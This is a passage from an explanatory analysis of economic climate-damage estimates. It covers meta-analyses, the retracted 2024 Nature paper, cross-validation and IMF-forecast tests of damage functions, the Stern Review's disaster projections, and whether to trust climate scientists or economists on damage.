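loss as % of GDP = 0.622*T*^1.5 + 1.775*T*^1.5 (if catastrophes count) + 1.997*T* (if growth effects count)

At 3°C of warming, the basic loss is 3.2% of GDP. Catastrophes add 9.2 percentage points and growth effects add 6.0. The catastrophe term is the largest and the least certain. Its standard error, 1.858, is larger than its coefficient, so the published estimates are compatible with anything from no extra loss to about 28% of GDP.

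Howard and Sterner weighted the terms by probability instead of simply adding all three. They used another study's estimates of a 62% chance that tipping points belong in the total and a 60% chance that growth effects do. This gives 12.6% at 3°C, or 7.1% with a narrower estimate of damage from tipping points. So their best estimate, like the DICE figure, depends heavily on judgements about which effects are real.

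Tol drew on much of the same literature and got about 2%, mainly because he selected and combined the studies differently. He analysed studies of weather shocks separately and left Burke's large losses out of his main curve. He also objected that the earlier, 2017 version of Howard and Sterner's analysis had misread some papers and counted some estimates twice. Howard and Sterner say that pooling estimates gives misleading results unless it adjusts for each study's method, since some methods capture effects that others miss. Both positions are reasonable, and the literature is small enough for such choices to determine the estimate.

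Tol's estimate for 3°C of warming ranges from a gain of about 4% to a loss of about 11%, two standard deviations either side of its central value. He accepts that the published estimates probably understate the true impact, but doubts that they do so enormously, because researchers would then have missed the most important effects for over 40 years.

It would be surprising if all the studies underestimated the damage, but it is possible, since studies that share a method also miss the same things. Even so, a particular higher number would need independent evidence of the missing damage.

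### How much people adapt

Neal's comparison also shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about adaptation. With local weather alone, the Burke equation gave a 28% loss and the Kahn equation 4%, although Neal's team used the same historical weather and climate models for both. The main difference is that only the Kahn equation allows for people eventually adapting to any climate.

Bilal and Känzig found similar effects in early and late periods, and infer that adaptation has made little difference so far. They concede that short-run swings in temperature reveal adaptation only imperfectly. If people adapted far more in future than they have in the past, the 53% estimate would be too high.

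Other economists compare places instead of years. People in Seville have had centuries to get used to their climate, so differences in income between Seville and Lyon include the effects of adaptation. But a projection based on this comparison assumes that Lyon, given Seville's climate, would function like Seville. It also leaves out the cost of adapting.

### The weather data themselves

Data sets of past temperatures don't agree exactly, though economists usually treat those temperatures as known. Schwarzwald, Lenssen and colleagues compared four reanalyses, reconstructions that combine observations with a weather model, in *Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections*. They found that the choice of reanalysis added more uncertainty to projections of deaths, payrolls and growth in GDP per person than the differences between climate models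 did.

Most of the effect came from fitting the damage equation. A small difference in how warm a region was in past hot years changes the estimated harm per degree, and a projection multiplies that change by several degrees of warming. Including this source of error increased the spread in damage estimates due to climate uncertainty by up to 300%.

Projections can also go wrong by adding the same warming to every day of the year. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner tested this shortcut in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, using data from 1,659 regions. In northern mid-latitudes, summers are warming faster than the yearly average, so the shortcut understates the damage. Further north, winters are warming fastest, so it overstates the damage. Worldwide, allowing for the seasons lowered projected mid-century annual growth by a further 0.05 percentage points, or about 16% of the damage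 estimated with the shortcut. This correction is much too small to explain why estimates range from 2% to 53%.

### The Energy Department's argument that damage is small

The US Department of Energy argued in a 2025 report on greenhouse gases that the economic damage from warming would be small. Its chapter *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* notes that the world has warmed by about 1.3°C since 1900, yet output per person rose sevenfold, average lifespan rose from 32 to 72 years, and the death rate from extreme weather fell by a factor of fifty. The chapter also quotes the IPCC's 2014 view that climate would matter less to most industries than changes in population, income and technology. It then argues that later studies have not shown a reliable effect on growth, and calls the impact on US GDP "negligible".

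The chapter is right that most projections describe slower improvement rather than absolute decline, so a projected 20% loss does not by itself mean collapse. But the historical record doesn't measure the damage, because sevenfold growth could have hidden a substantial climate loss. The IPCC's 2014 statement only ranks climate below other influences, so it is also compatible with large losses.

More than 85 scientists and other experts, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a rebuttal of the whole report in September 2025 and accused it of citing research selectively. The economics chapter does this in places. It cites Tol for the claim that later work overturned the finding that warming harms growth in poor countries, and adds that some studies find poor countries as likely to benefit from warming as rich ones. Tol did find that studies of temperature and growth disagree,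 but he also concluded that poorer countries are much more vulnerable. The chapter also illustrates the case against strong climate policy with a 2018 version of DICE, in which the best policy allows 3.5°C of warming. According to Neal and colleagues, the figure is about 2.7°C in DICE-2023 and falls to about 1.7°C with their own damage estimates.

The chapter also misinterprets a 2021 study in which Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton compared 800 versions of the equation linking temperature to GDP. It reports their 95% confidence interval for the effect of very high emissions on GDP by 2100 as a loss of 86% to a gain of 388%, and concludes that the net effect is "likely positive". But a loss can't exceed 100%, while a gain has no limit, so the gains look bigger. An 86% loss multiplies output by 0.14, and a 388% gain multiplies it by 4.88. If the uncertainty about growth rates is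 symmetrical, the middle of the interval is the square root of 0.14 × 4.88, or about 0.83, which is a loss of 17%.

This doesn't make 17% a good estimate. An interval that includes both ruin and a fivefold gain provides almost no information about the size of the damage. Nath and colleagues report that the version Newell's team preferred implies a loss of 1–3%. Whether a loss that small is negligible is partly a matter of values, and 3% of US GDP today is roughly $900 billion a year.

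### The retracted *Nature* paper

*The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024, had problems with data, persistence and statistical uncertainty. In it, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany projected that average income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11–29%. Emissions choices would make little difference before then. The loss would be $38 trillion a year by 2049 and, with high emissions, 62% of world GDP by 2100.

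The paper used economic data from regions within countries, such as states and provinces, instead of national totals. It also looked at daily swings in temperature and rainfall as well as yearly averages, and allowed a change in the weather to affect growth for up to ten years. This added detail was an advance, but it also created more ways for errors in the data to affect the result.

*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang traced much of the projected loss to data from one country, Uzbekistan. According to Retraction Watch (2025), they pointed out that the 62% loss was about three times larger than similar earlier estimates, but close to them once they removed the Uzbek data. The errors were in Uzbekistan's figures for 1995–1999.

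One small country can matter this much because a regression minimises squared errors, so a growth figure ten times further from the fitted line than a typical one counts a hundred times as much. If several such figures happen to coincide with unusual weather, they distort the estimated effect of weather on growth, and the projection then applies that estimate to the whole world for decades.

The second critique, made by Schötz (2025) in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, was that the original paper divided each country into about 20 regions on average but calculated its uncertainty as if the regions were independent. Regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together. Schötz measured this with the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the equation does not explain. The average correlation between the residuals of two regions in the same country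 was 0.65, with averages of 0.76 in the United States and 0.79 in China.

For a simple average, *n* observations with a correlation of *ρ* carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5. Dividing a country into 20 parts therefore adds much less information than it seems to.

The precision of a regression also depends on how similar the weather is across regions. A rough rule is to replace *ρ* with the correlation of the residuals multiplied by the correlation of the weather. The 20 regions would then count as about 2.8 independent ones if the weather had a correlation of 0.5, and as the full 20 if it had none. Neighbouring regions usually share heatwaves and droughts, so the true figure is likely to be well below 20. Schötz argues that the correlation of the residuals alone shows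 that a correction is necessary, although the weather affects how much difference the correction makes.

When Schötz allowed for correlation within countries, annual mean temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect. The original paper had found that the damage from high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but with the correction this did not happen before 2100. Several tests also favoured an equation with no climate variables. The corrected uncertainty range includes both very large losses and none, so these results do not show that the damage is zero, but they do show that the paper's evidence was weaker than it appeared.

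Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls to limit the influence of other anomalies, and allowed for some correlation between regions. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) presented the new results:

| | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Income loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
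| Annual damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The percentages average regional losses, weighted by population, so poor and populous regions count for more than they would in a dollar total. Because the revision shifted damage towards poorer regions, the dollar figure fell proportionally more than the percentage did.

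Bearpark and colleagues removed Uzbekistan from the data and got a much lower loss. Kotz and colleagues then corrected the data and changed the method at the same time, so the small change in their estimate, from 19% to 17%, does not show that the original method was robust.

The treatment of correlation between regions also remains in dispute. In a statement to Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) said the correlations weaken with distance, and that the main analysis therefore ignored them beyond 500 kilometres. Schötz replied that regions are correlated because they share an economy, not because they are close. His figures for the original equation support this. For regions in the same country, the average correlation was 0.65 when they were less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 when they were further apart. For regions less than 1,000 kilometres apart but in different countries, it was 0.17.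 PIK said the revision also reports results with a 1,000-kilometre limit and with whole countries treated as clusters, as Schötz had suggested.

*Nature* considered the changes too substantial for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the original oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review, but gave no date. The only replacement at the time was the August revision, which had not been peer reviewed. They maintained that other research supports their broad conclusions that climate damage is substantial, costs more than ambitious emissions cuts, and falls hardest on poor countries that did least to cause it. Many studies do support the last of these. Agreement that the damage is "substantial" is less informative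 when published estimates differ by a factor of 20 or more.

By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had used the estimate to update its scenarios of how climate change could affect the economy, and the new losses were larger than the earlier ones. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defended the paper's approach and reported that the institute's own projections, from different data, had the same sign and order of magnitude. It also described a critique by Hopper on the website of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks. Hopper argued that adding up ten years of delayed effects without letting them fade had probably exaggerated the damage.

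The retraction also affects estimates that drew on the paper. Howard and Sterner had included it in their meta-analysis. When they later tested replacing it with the results of Bearpark and colleagues, the contribution of growth effects to the loss at 3°C fell from 6.0% of GDP to 3.1%, and the new coefficient was smaller than its standard error.

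## Have damage estimates been tested against actual growth?

Nobody can yet check an estimate of economic damage in 2100 the way Hausfather's team checked old temperature projections. Even in 2100, nobody will be able to compare the actual economy with one that experienced no further warming.

The damage in any single year is also small compared with everything else that affects an economy. Even Bilal and Känzig's 53% loss, spread evenly over the rest of the century, would lower annual growth by only about one percentage point. The IMF's one-year-ahead forecasts of growth in income per person are off by an average of 2.8 points.

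Economists can still test some of what goes into the estimates. They can fit an equation to part of the historical record and see how well it predicts the rest. They can also take an independent growth forecast, subtract the damage a formula implies, and see whether the result is closer to actual growth than the original forecast was.

### Predicting data the equation has not seen

An equation with enough terms can fit almost any set of past data, including its accidents. Cross-validation guards against this. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits the equation to the remainder and then scores its predictions for the part set aside. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, did this for 800 versions of the regression linking temperature to income per person, using the same data as Burke and colleagues. The 800 versions are all the combinations of four choices:

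- Temperature can enter in five ways: not at all, as a straight line, as a quadratic or cubic curve, or as a more flexible curve.
- Rainfall can enter in the same five ways.
- The weather can affect growth or the level of output, with or without the weather of earlier years, which makes four options.
- There are eight sets of controls for trends that have nothing to do with the weather.

They split the data in three ways. In the forecast test, they fitted each equation to about 20 years of data and predicted the next five, then repeated this for later periods. They also ran the test backwards, predicting earlier years from later ones. Finally, they divided the data randomly into five parts and predicted each part from the other four.

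An equation fitted to data up to 2005 can't predict the world recession of 2009. For the forward and backward tests, Newell and colleagues therefore first removed each country's average growth and the changes in growth that all countries, or all countries in a region, shared each year. The scores show how well an equation explains the remaining ups and downs, not how well it would forecast growth itself.

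In the forecast test, 63% of the equations had a typical error larger than the ordinary spread of growth rates, so predicting average growth would have been about as good or better. The worst equations gave each country its own curved trend, which can fit past growth closely and then point in the wrong direction. Burke's preferred equation, which has trends of this kind, had a typical error of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 5.0 to 5.4 for the equations without them.

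In equations without country trends, changing the temperature curve or leaving temperature out changed the typical error by less than 1%. Newell and colleagues used a procedure that repeatedly discards the worst equation until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. This left 60 equations in the forecast test, 53 in the backward test and 32 in the random one. Burke's equation was in none of these groups. The remaining equations included both growth effects and level effects, and the data could not rule out that the best equation had no temperature in it.

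Temperature may still affect growth. Even a flexible temperature curve explains only about 0.4% of the variation in growth that remains after the controls. If that effect is entirely real, including it should reduce the typical prediction error by only about 0.2%, because √(1 − 0.004) is about 0.998. A few thousand noisy observations can't reliably reveal an improvement that small. But whether such a small effect compounds makes an enormous difference by 2100, and the surviving equations differ on whether it does.

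| Surviving equations | 95% range for the effect of very high emissions on world GDP in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Growth effect | 84% loss to 359% gain |
| Level effect | 8.5% loss to 1.8% gain |

(The slightly wider interval that the Energy Department quoted comes from the growth equations with a curved response to temperature.)

Newell and colleagues lean towards level effects. In their growth equations that include earlier years' weather, the harm from a hot year is followed by a recovery of about the same size, as expected for a level effect. However, they could not exclude growth effects at the 95% confidence level. They also found that heat lowers the level of output in poor countries with average temperatures above 18°C, but this result is significant only at the 10% level.

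They also found an example of how fragile the growth estimates are. To include earlier years' weather, they had to drop about 4% of Burke's observations. When they fitted Burke's own equation to the remaining 96%, the projected loss in 2100 rose from 23% to 49%.

Newer work has not found a much better predictor. In *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) searched 708 weather variables across 203 countries for predictors of growth, after removing obvious errors and shocks such as the Gulf War from the economic data. Average annual temperature and its square had no predictive power. The most consistent predictor was the square of the previous year's maximum humidity, but it was weak, and with so many candidates, part of its success may be luck. They suggest that prediction may fail because the relationship between weather and growth changes over time, which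 is the problem Lucas described.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, think more data will not solve this. The effect of climate differs between regions and changes as countries get richer, and there are too few observations to estimate all these differences, so every equation has to leave some of them out. Curtin and Burgess add that this does not refute the idea that carbon emissions do economic harm.

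### Using IMF forecasts as a world without new warming

Cross-validation compares equations with each other. To compare damage functions with actual growth, Emmerling and colleagues needed an estimate of how each country would have grown without new climate effects. They used the forecasts the IMF publishes every autumn in its World Economic Outlook, which cover more than 180 countries for the current year and the next five.

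IMF economists know a great deal about each country's debts, trade and policies, but Emmerling and colleagues found no sign that the IMF systematically used climate projections in its growth forecasts. A forecast made in 2014 may include the effects of past warming, because forecasters partly extrapolate from past growth, but it shouldn't include the effects of later warming. Any new climate damage should therefore be part of the gap between the forecast and actual growth, along with the effects of wars, commodity crashes and other events the forecasters didn't anticipate.

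Emmerling and colleagues ran a placebo test, estimating Burke's equation once with actual growth and once with forecast growth. With actual growth, they found the same pattern as Burke. The pattern disappeared in forecasts made a year or more ahead. It was still partly visible in forecasts for the current year, which makes sense because most of the year's weather has already happened by autumn.

In the placebo test, two of the 20 temperature coefficients for forecasts one to five years ahead are significant at the 5% level, across Burke's equation and a similar one from Kahn and colleagues. Chance alone would produce about one, so the excess is not a serious problem.

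Emmerling and colleagues also take the result as evidence that temperature affects growth. If the link between the two came from slow changes in institutions or industry that happened to coincide with temperature changes, forecasters would have known about those slow changes and the link would have appeared in their forecasts too. This is a good argument against slow, foreseeable causes but a much weaker one against surprises. An unexpected fall in commodity prices that happened to coincide with a hot year would also affect growth without affecting the forecast.

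The main test has four steps:

1. Take the forecast from a base year, such as 2014, and turn it into a path for GDP per person over the next five years.
2. Use a damage function to calculate the effect of changes in the climate since the base year, and adjust the path by that amount.
3. Measure the average gap between the path and actual GDP per person, ignoring its direction, as a percentage of GDP per person in the base year.
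4. Repeat this for each base year from 2010 to 2014, which gives five windows from 2011–2015 to 2015–2019, and average the results.

They tried nine damage functions. Seven were DICE, COACCH, Howard and Sterner's meta-analysis, and the regressions of Burke, of Kahn, of Kalkuhl and Wenz, and of Bilal and Känzig. The other two were a 2022 regression by Kotz's team, separate from the retracted paper, and a 2025 regression by Berkay Akyapı, Matthieu Bellon and Emanuele Massetti, based on drought, extreme heat and mild days. Bellon and Massetti also worked on the IMF test, and Emmerling had worked on COACCH.

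### The results

Without any adjustment, the forecasts missed by an average of 6.25% of base-year GDP per person. By the fifth year, the average miss was 10.24%. The table shows how many percentage points each adjustment took off these errors. A negative number means the adjustment made the error worse.

| Adjustment to the forecast | Cut in average error | Cut in fifth-year error |
|---|---|---|
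| Howard and Sterner | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Kotz and colleagues (2022) | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| COACCH | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| DICE | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Burke and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Kahn and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Akyapı and colleagues | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Bilal and Känzig | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Random shocks of 1% up or down | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Removing the IMF's usual optimism | 0.56 | 1.31 |

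Seven of the nine functions reduced the average error, the best by about 6%. Correcting for the IMF's usual optimism, without using any climate information, reduced it by 9%.

The IMF's forecasts of growth for the following year were about 0.9 percentage points too high on average between 1990 and 2023. The optimism adjustment used the average error over the whole period, so it relied on hindsight. Forecasters overestimate growth mostly in recessions, and there is less evidence of a systematic error at other times, which fits what An and colleagues found about private forecasters. The optimism goes back to the 1970s, before most of the recent warming, so climate damage can't be its main cause.

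This makes the ranking hard to interpret. If forecasts are usually too high, a function that predicts losses everywhere will tend to improve them, whether or not the losses are real. Larger predicted losses will help more, until they make the forecasts too low. Howard and Sterner's function may have beaten DICE for this reason alone, and Emmerling and colleagues say they cannot rule this out.

Differences between countries provide a better test. Most damage functions predict larger losses in some countries, usually hot ones. If they are right, those countries should fall furthest short of their forecasts. General optimism in the forecasts couldn't produce that pattern by itself. Emmerling and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the global average rather than from differences between countries. Several functions, including those of Kalkuhl and Wenz and of Kotz's team, did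 worse at explaining which countries would fall short. The test therefore provides some support for the predicted direction of the effect, but very little for how the functions distribute losses among countries.

Emmerling and colleagues nevertheless used the scores to estimate the damage already done in Europe. They combined the five functions that had improved the forecasts without clearly making them worse at explaining differences between countries, and gave more weight to those that had done better. They estimated that warming since 2010 had lowered European GDP by about 1.0% by 2023. Howard and Sterner's function has 55% of the weight in this figure, so the problem of the IMF's optimism applies here too. Including the functions of Kalkuhl and Wenz and of Kotz's team raises the estimate to 1.5%.

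### Contractions that did not happen

Bilal and Känzig's function made the forecasts worse in three of the five windows. Starting from the 2014 forecasts, it implied that GDP per person would shrink or stagnate by 2019 in several countries that actually grew. Emmerling and colleagues single out Canada, Japan, Egypt, Eritrea and Madagascar as countries where the function conflicted with actual growth.

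The function could still be right if these countries would have grown much faster without the warming. But that would mean the IMF was far too pessimistic about them, when it is usually too optimistic. Losses that large would also have been hard to miss at the time.

Emmerling and colleagues applied one set of the function's coefficients to each world region, so Canada got the response estimated for North America as a whole. A poor result for one country may partly reflect that shortcut. The function also reduced the error in the fifth year by 0.22 points, a better result than DICE's. It may therefore have been less accurate about the timing of the losses than about their total after five years. Emmerling and colleagues conclude that the function probably exaggerates the short-run effect of temperature, but they say this does not refute its long-run estimates.

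Burke's function passed the same test, but its effects are small in any one year, so five years of ordinary growth can't rule it out. Passing is therefore weak evidence for its projection of a 23% loss by 2100.

### How little warming the test covers

The world warmed by only about 0.2°C during the test. With warming of 0.9°C in 2014 and 1.1°C in 2019, DICE implies an additional loss of

0.003467 × (1.1² − 0.9²) = 0.0014

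or 0.14% of GDP. The typical forecast was off by about 10% after five years. Even if DICE were exactly right, it could have improved the forecasts by only a tiny amount, and nobody could confidently tell that improvement from chance.

The five windows also overlap heavily and together cover only nine years. Emmerling and colleagues left out the financial crisis and the pandemic because those shocks would have obscured any effect of the climate. This was sensible, but if warming does much of its harm by making crises worse, the test would miss that harm. The test also provides no information about 3°C of warming or about tipping points.

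A slow loss of growth would be especially hard to detect. IMF forecasts usually overestimate growth by 0.9 percentage points a year, which is nearly as large as the slowdown that would halve world income in 2100 relative to the baseline. To find such a slowdown in the forecast errors, economists would have to show that the overestimates had grown as the world warmed, and nine years are too few to show that. The test works better on damage functions that predict large immediate losses.

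### The Stern Review's disaster costs

Some older predictions gave figures for years that have now passed. The best known are in the *Stern Review*, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned from the economist Nicholas Stern. It projected the cost of storms, floods and other extreme weather.

The Review started from average losses of about 0.2% of world GDP a year. For its lower path, it assumed that this share would grow by 2% a year. For its upper path, the growth rate itself rose by one percentage point each decade, from 2% at the start to 3% in 2015, 4% in 2025 and eventually 6% in 2045. Starting in 2005, this gives:

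| Year | Lower path | Upper path |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.30% of world GDP | 0.33% |
| 2050 | 0.49% | 1.06% |

The Review said that these figures were probably too low, partly because they left out small disasters and some regions.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who has criticised this part of the Review since 2007, has compared its projection with loss records from the insurer Munich Re, a source the Review also used. In *Off Target*, Pielke (2023) found that losses up to 2022 exceeded the projected share of GDP only in 2017, when hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck. In total, the projection was about $1 trillion too high.

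Pielke's *Bad Science, Big Consequences* extends the comparison to 2025, setting losses of about $200 billion against a projection of "more than $500 billion". The projected figure looks too high, because applying the Review's method to 2025 world GDP of roughly $117 trillion gives about $350–380 billion. Actual losses were still little more than half of that estimate.

Pielke also says that if the projection had been right, losses in about half of all years should have exceeded the projected average. This test is too strict, because a few terrible years account for much of the world's disaster losses, so most years fall below the average. But the cumulative shortfall, which does not depend on this test, is large enough to show that the projection has been too high so far. The record does not show why. The weather may have turned out less destructive than the Review expected, or people may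 have protected themselves better.

Pielke's criticism of the Review's sources is only partly convincing. He argues that the Review took a trend of 1% a year from a study of past losses and turned it into 2%. However, the sentence he quotes describes the trend since 1970 as significant "at 1%", which looks like a level of statistical significance, not a rate of growth. He is more convincing when he points out that the same study found no significant trend from 1950 to 2005, and that the Review gave no source for growth rates that rise every decade.

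Most of the Review's claims are about future years. Its two paths are still close together in 2025, so data so far can barely test the acceleration that takes the upper path to 1% of GDP by 2050. The Review also said that extreme weather could cost several per cent of GDP a year if temperatures kept rising after 2050. Its most famous claim is that climate change would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world GDP every year, "now and forever". This can't be tested against annual GDP because it combines possible losses over the next two centuries and beyond into one constant figure, rather than predicting a 5% loss in any particular year.

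Supporters think the Review erred in the other direction. CCCEP's *Stern Review 15th anniversary* (2021), slides from a research centre run by the London School of Economics and the University of Leeds, says the Review underestimated both the likely warming and the damage it would do. The Review may still have underestimated the damage at 3°C, even though disaster losses over its first two decades were lower than it projected.

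## Should climate scientists or economists be trusted on economic damage?

Past economic growth data can't yet show how much 3°C of warming would cost, so people often choose between estimates by deciding which experts to trust. In surveys, climate scientists have tended to expect worse losses than economists. Neither group can answer the question alone, because the cost depends on both the physical effects of warming and how economies respond. Climate scientists are better at judging which dangers the models leave out, while economists are better at judging how far people can work around a loss.

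### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase to describe experts judging matters outside their competence. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran studies and found that the doses did not work.

Ballantyne defines experts as people who have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields "hybridized". The cost of warming is one such question, since it involves rainfall, crops, disease, trade and public debt. Ballantyne argues that experts from one field who recognise that a question is hybridized have a reason to lower their confidence. He objects to their holding confident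 opinions about it, but not to their investigating it.

Trespassers might reply that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, or that their own evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne thinks either claim is rarely true when a question is still in dispute. Trespassers might also say that their skills carry over, a reply he tests against research on learning. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. Their knowledge carried over because the same principle applied at both depths. But knowledge often fails to carry over when the setting changes. Brazilian children who calculated prices correctly while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

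Climate scientists can project temperature successfully because they rely on physical laws that have no counterpart in economics, so their success is weak evidence that they could forecast GDP. Their habit of averaging the results of many models might carry over better. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), climate scientists do this routinely, whereas economists usually pick one family of damage formulas and assume it is correct.

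Economists also make claims outside their field, because every damage function contains assumptions about the physical world. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) points out that Nordhaus justified leaving tipping points out of a damage function by citing a paper which had warned that several could be reached this century. The climate scientist Tim Lenton co-wrote that paper. The economist Steve Keen quotes Lenton and a colleague, Ciscar, on the "huge gulf" between scientists and economists over tipping points.

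In Ballantyne's sense, people can be experts in a field whose evidence is incomplete and whose methods are unreliable. Economists know more than anyone else about how to estimate economic damage, but they have no record of getting long-run estimates right, so their expertise doesn't by itself mean we should defer to them.

Critics think Ballantyne draws the boundaries too firmly. Noah Smith asks who gets to define them in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on the blog Noahpinion. The question is fair here because a discipline could claim a subject without being good at it. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A climate scientist writing for Skeptical Science suggests simply telling people when one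 is speaking as a citizen and not as an expert.

Experts can also avoid trespassing by making conditional claims. An oceanographer can say how often a port would flood after a metre of sea level rise, and an economist can say what would happen to trade if the port flooded that often. Ballantyne counts such claims as within an expert's own field. He also recommends that experts work with people from the other field who can test their answers. The sector models described earlier are built in roughly this way, using crop or health estimates from specialists.

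### What economists expect

Natural scientists and economists have disagreed about the economic damage from warming for more than thirty years. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed nineteen natural and social scientists in depth about the economic effects of warming. Their estimates varied widely, and the natural scientists expected far larger losses than the mainstream economists did. With only a few people from each discipline, the interviews are a poor guide to how much the professions as a whole disagreed, and they can't show which side was right.

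The economist Robert Pindyck argued that the precision of the models' results is an illusion, because some of the inputs are arbitrary but have a large effect. He therefore proposed consulting both economists and climate scientists, and in 2019 he published a survey of experts on damage, emissions and discount rates (how much less a future loss counts than a present one). His respondents gave slightly higher damage estimates than economists had given in a 2015 survey, in which the median estimated loss at 3°C of warming was 5% of world GDP and the mean was 9.2%.

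Pindyck's survey approach replaces one modeller's opinion with the opinions of many people, so the result depends less on any one person's unusual views. But it adds no new observations of a hotter world, and many respondents have read the studies, or built the models, that the survey is supposed to improve on.

*Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2021) reports the largest survey of this kind. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University's law school, ran both this survey and the 2015 one. It invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in 45 leading journals, and 738 (34%) replied. For each of several scenarios, respondents gave low, middle and high estimates of the loss, including both lost production and harm outside the market, and allowing for adaptation and its cost.

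| Scenario | Median loss of world GDP | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C in 2025 | 1% | 2.2% | 2.9 points |
| 3°C in 2075 | 5% | 8.5% | 7.6 points |
| 5°C in 2130 | 10% | 16.1% | 13.3 points |
| 7°C in 2220 | 20% | 25.2% | 20.7 points |

Only 212 to 342 people, or about 10–16% of those invited, answered the forecasting questions, so the 34% response rate does not apply to these numbers. Fewer than a third of all respondents listed damage estimates among their specialities. Howard and Sylvan found that answers were similar across groups of respondents and did not depend on how late people replied. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is not direct evidence about the people who never replied.

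A few answers to the February 2021 survey were very strange. Under the lighter trimming that Howard and Sylvan had used in 2015, estimates of the loss in 2025 would have run as high as 45% of GDP, but the world economy that year was nowhere near that far below any plausible baseline. *Valuing Climate Damages* (National Academies, 2017) warns in an appendix that experts, like most people, have little practice stating their beliefs as probabilities and are often poorly calibrated.

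Howard and Sylvan dropped the highest and lowest 5% of answers. They chose this cut-off partly because it brought the near-term estimates into line with the published literature, so the near-term agreement does not independently confirm that literature. The medians are safer to use than the means because trimming hardly changed them.

The survey also assumed economic growth. Each scenario included a world GDP figure based on DICE, and the figure for 2220 was about 21 times the one for 2025. An economist who answered "20%" for 7°C of warming was therefore describing a world that still produced about 17 times as much as in 2025. A respondent who thought 7°C of warming would end economic growth could express this only by giving a very large percentage loss, which the trimming might then have removed.

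### What 68 climate scientists said

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a report by Jesse Abrams and two colleagues. They consulted 68 climate scientists from 12 countries through a survey and workshops and collected the answers anonymously, according to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*. The scientists largely agreed that current damage functions understate the risk.

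They objected most to the use of global average temperature, because people experience climate change through heatwaves, floods and droughts, which may barely affect the average. They also said that the models treat warming as a small shock to a stable economy, when disasters can hit several sectors at once or strike again before a place has recovered. Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume, new report warns* describes the report's example of Puerto Rico, which had not fully recovered from Hurricane Irma when Maria struck later in 2017, or from Maria when Fiona struck in 2022.

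The report's example of the 2021 Texas winter storm is less convincing. The storm caused an estimated $195 billion in losses with little effect on global temperature, which shows that averages don't reflect expensive events. But it was a spell of extreme cold, which warming generally makes rarer, so it is not a good example of damage that climate change will add.

*Recalibrating climate risk*, Altiorem's summary of the report, describes an "Expert-Calibrated Damage Function" that combines several formulas, includes thresholds for collapse and gives losses of 44–88% at 3°C. Abrams's team built this model with the help of the scientists' judgements rather than by averaging 68 forecasts of GDP, so the figures also depend on which formulas the team included and where it put the thresholds.

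A simplified example shows how much the thresholds can matter. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming and reaches 100% at a collapse temperature *T*꜀. The loss at 3°C is then (3/*T*꜀)²:

| Assumed collapse temperature | Loss at 3°C |
|---|---|
| 6°C | 25% |
| 5°C | 36% |
| 4°C | 56% |

In this example, the loss at 3°C depends entirely on the assumed temperature of collapse. The Exeter function is more elaborate, but a threshold in any such function needs evidence about when economies fail, which expertise in atmospheric science doesn't provide.

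The scientists who took part may also be unrepresentative. Carbon Tracker's press release doesn't say how many were invited or how many declined. Net Zero Investor's *‘Toolkit is broken’* reports that Abrams and colleagues found scientists reluctant to comment outside their discipline, and called this "an important finding itself". This reluctance is the modesty Ballantyne recommends, but it also means that those who took part may have been unusually confident, or unusually worried about the models. Their answers can't show what share of climate scientists would accept a loss of 44% or more, although 68 volunteers can still identify real faults in a damage function.

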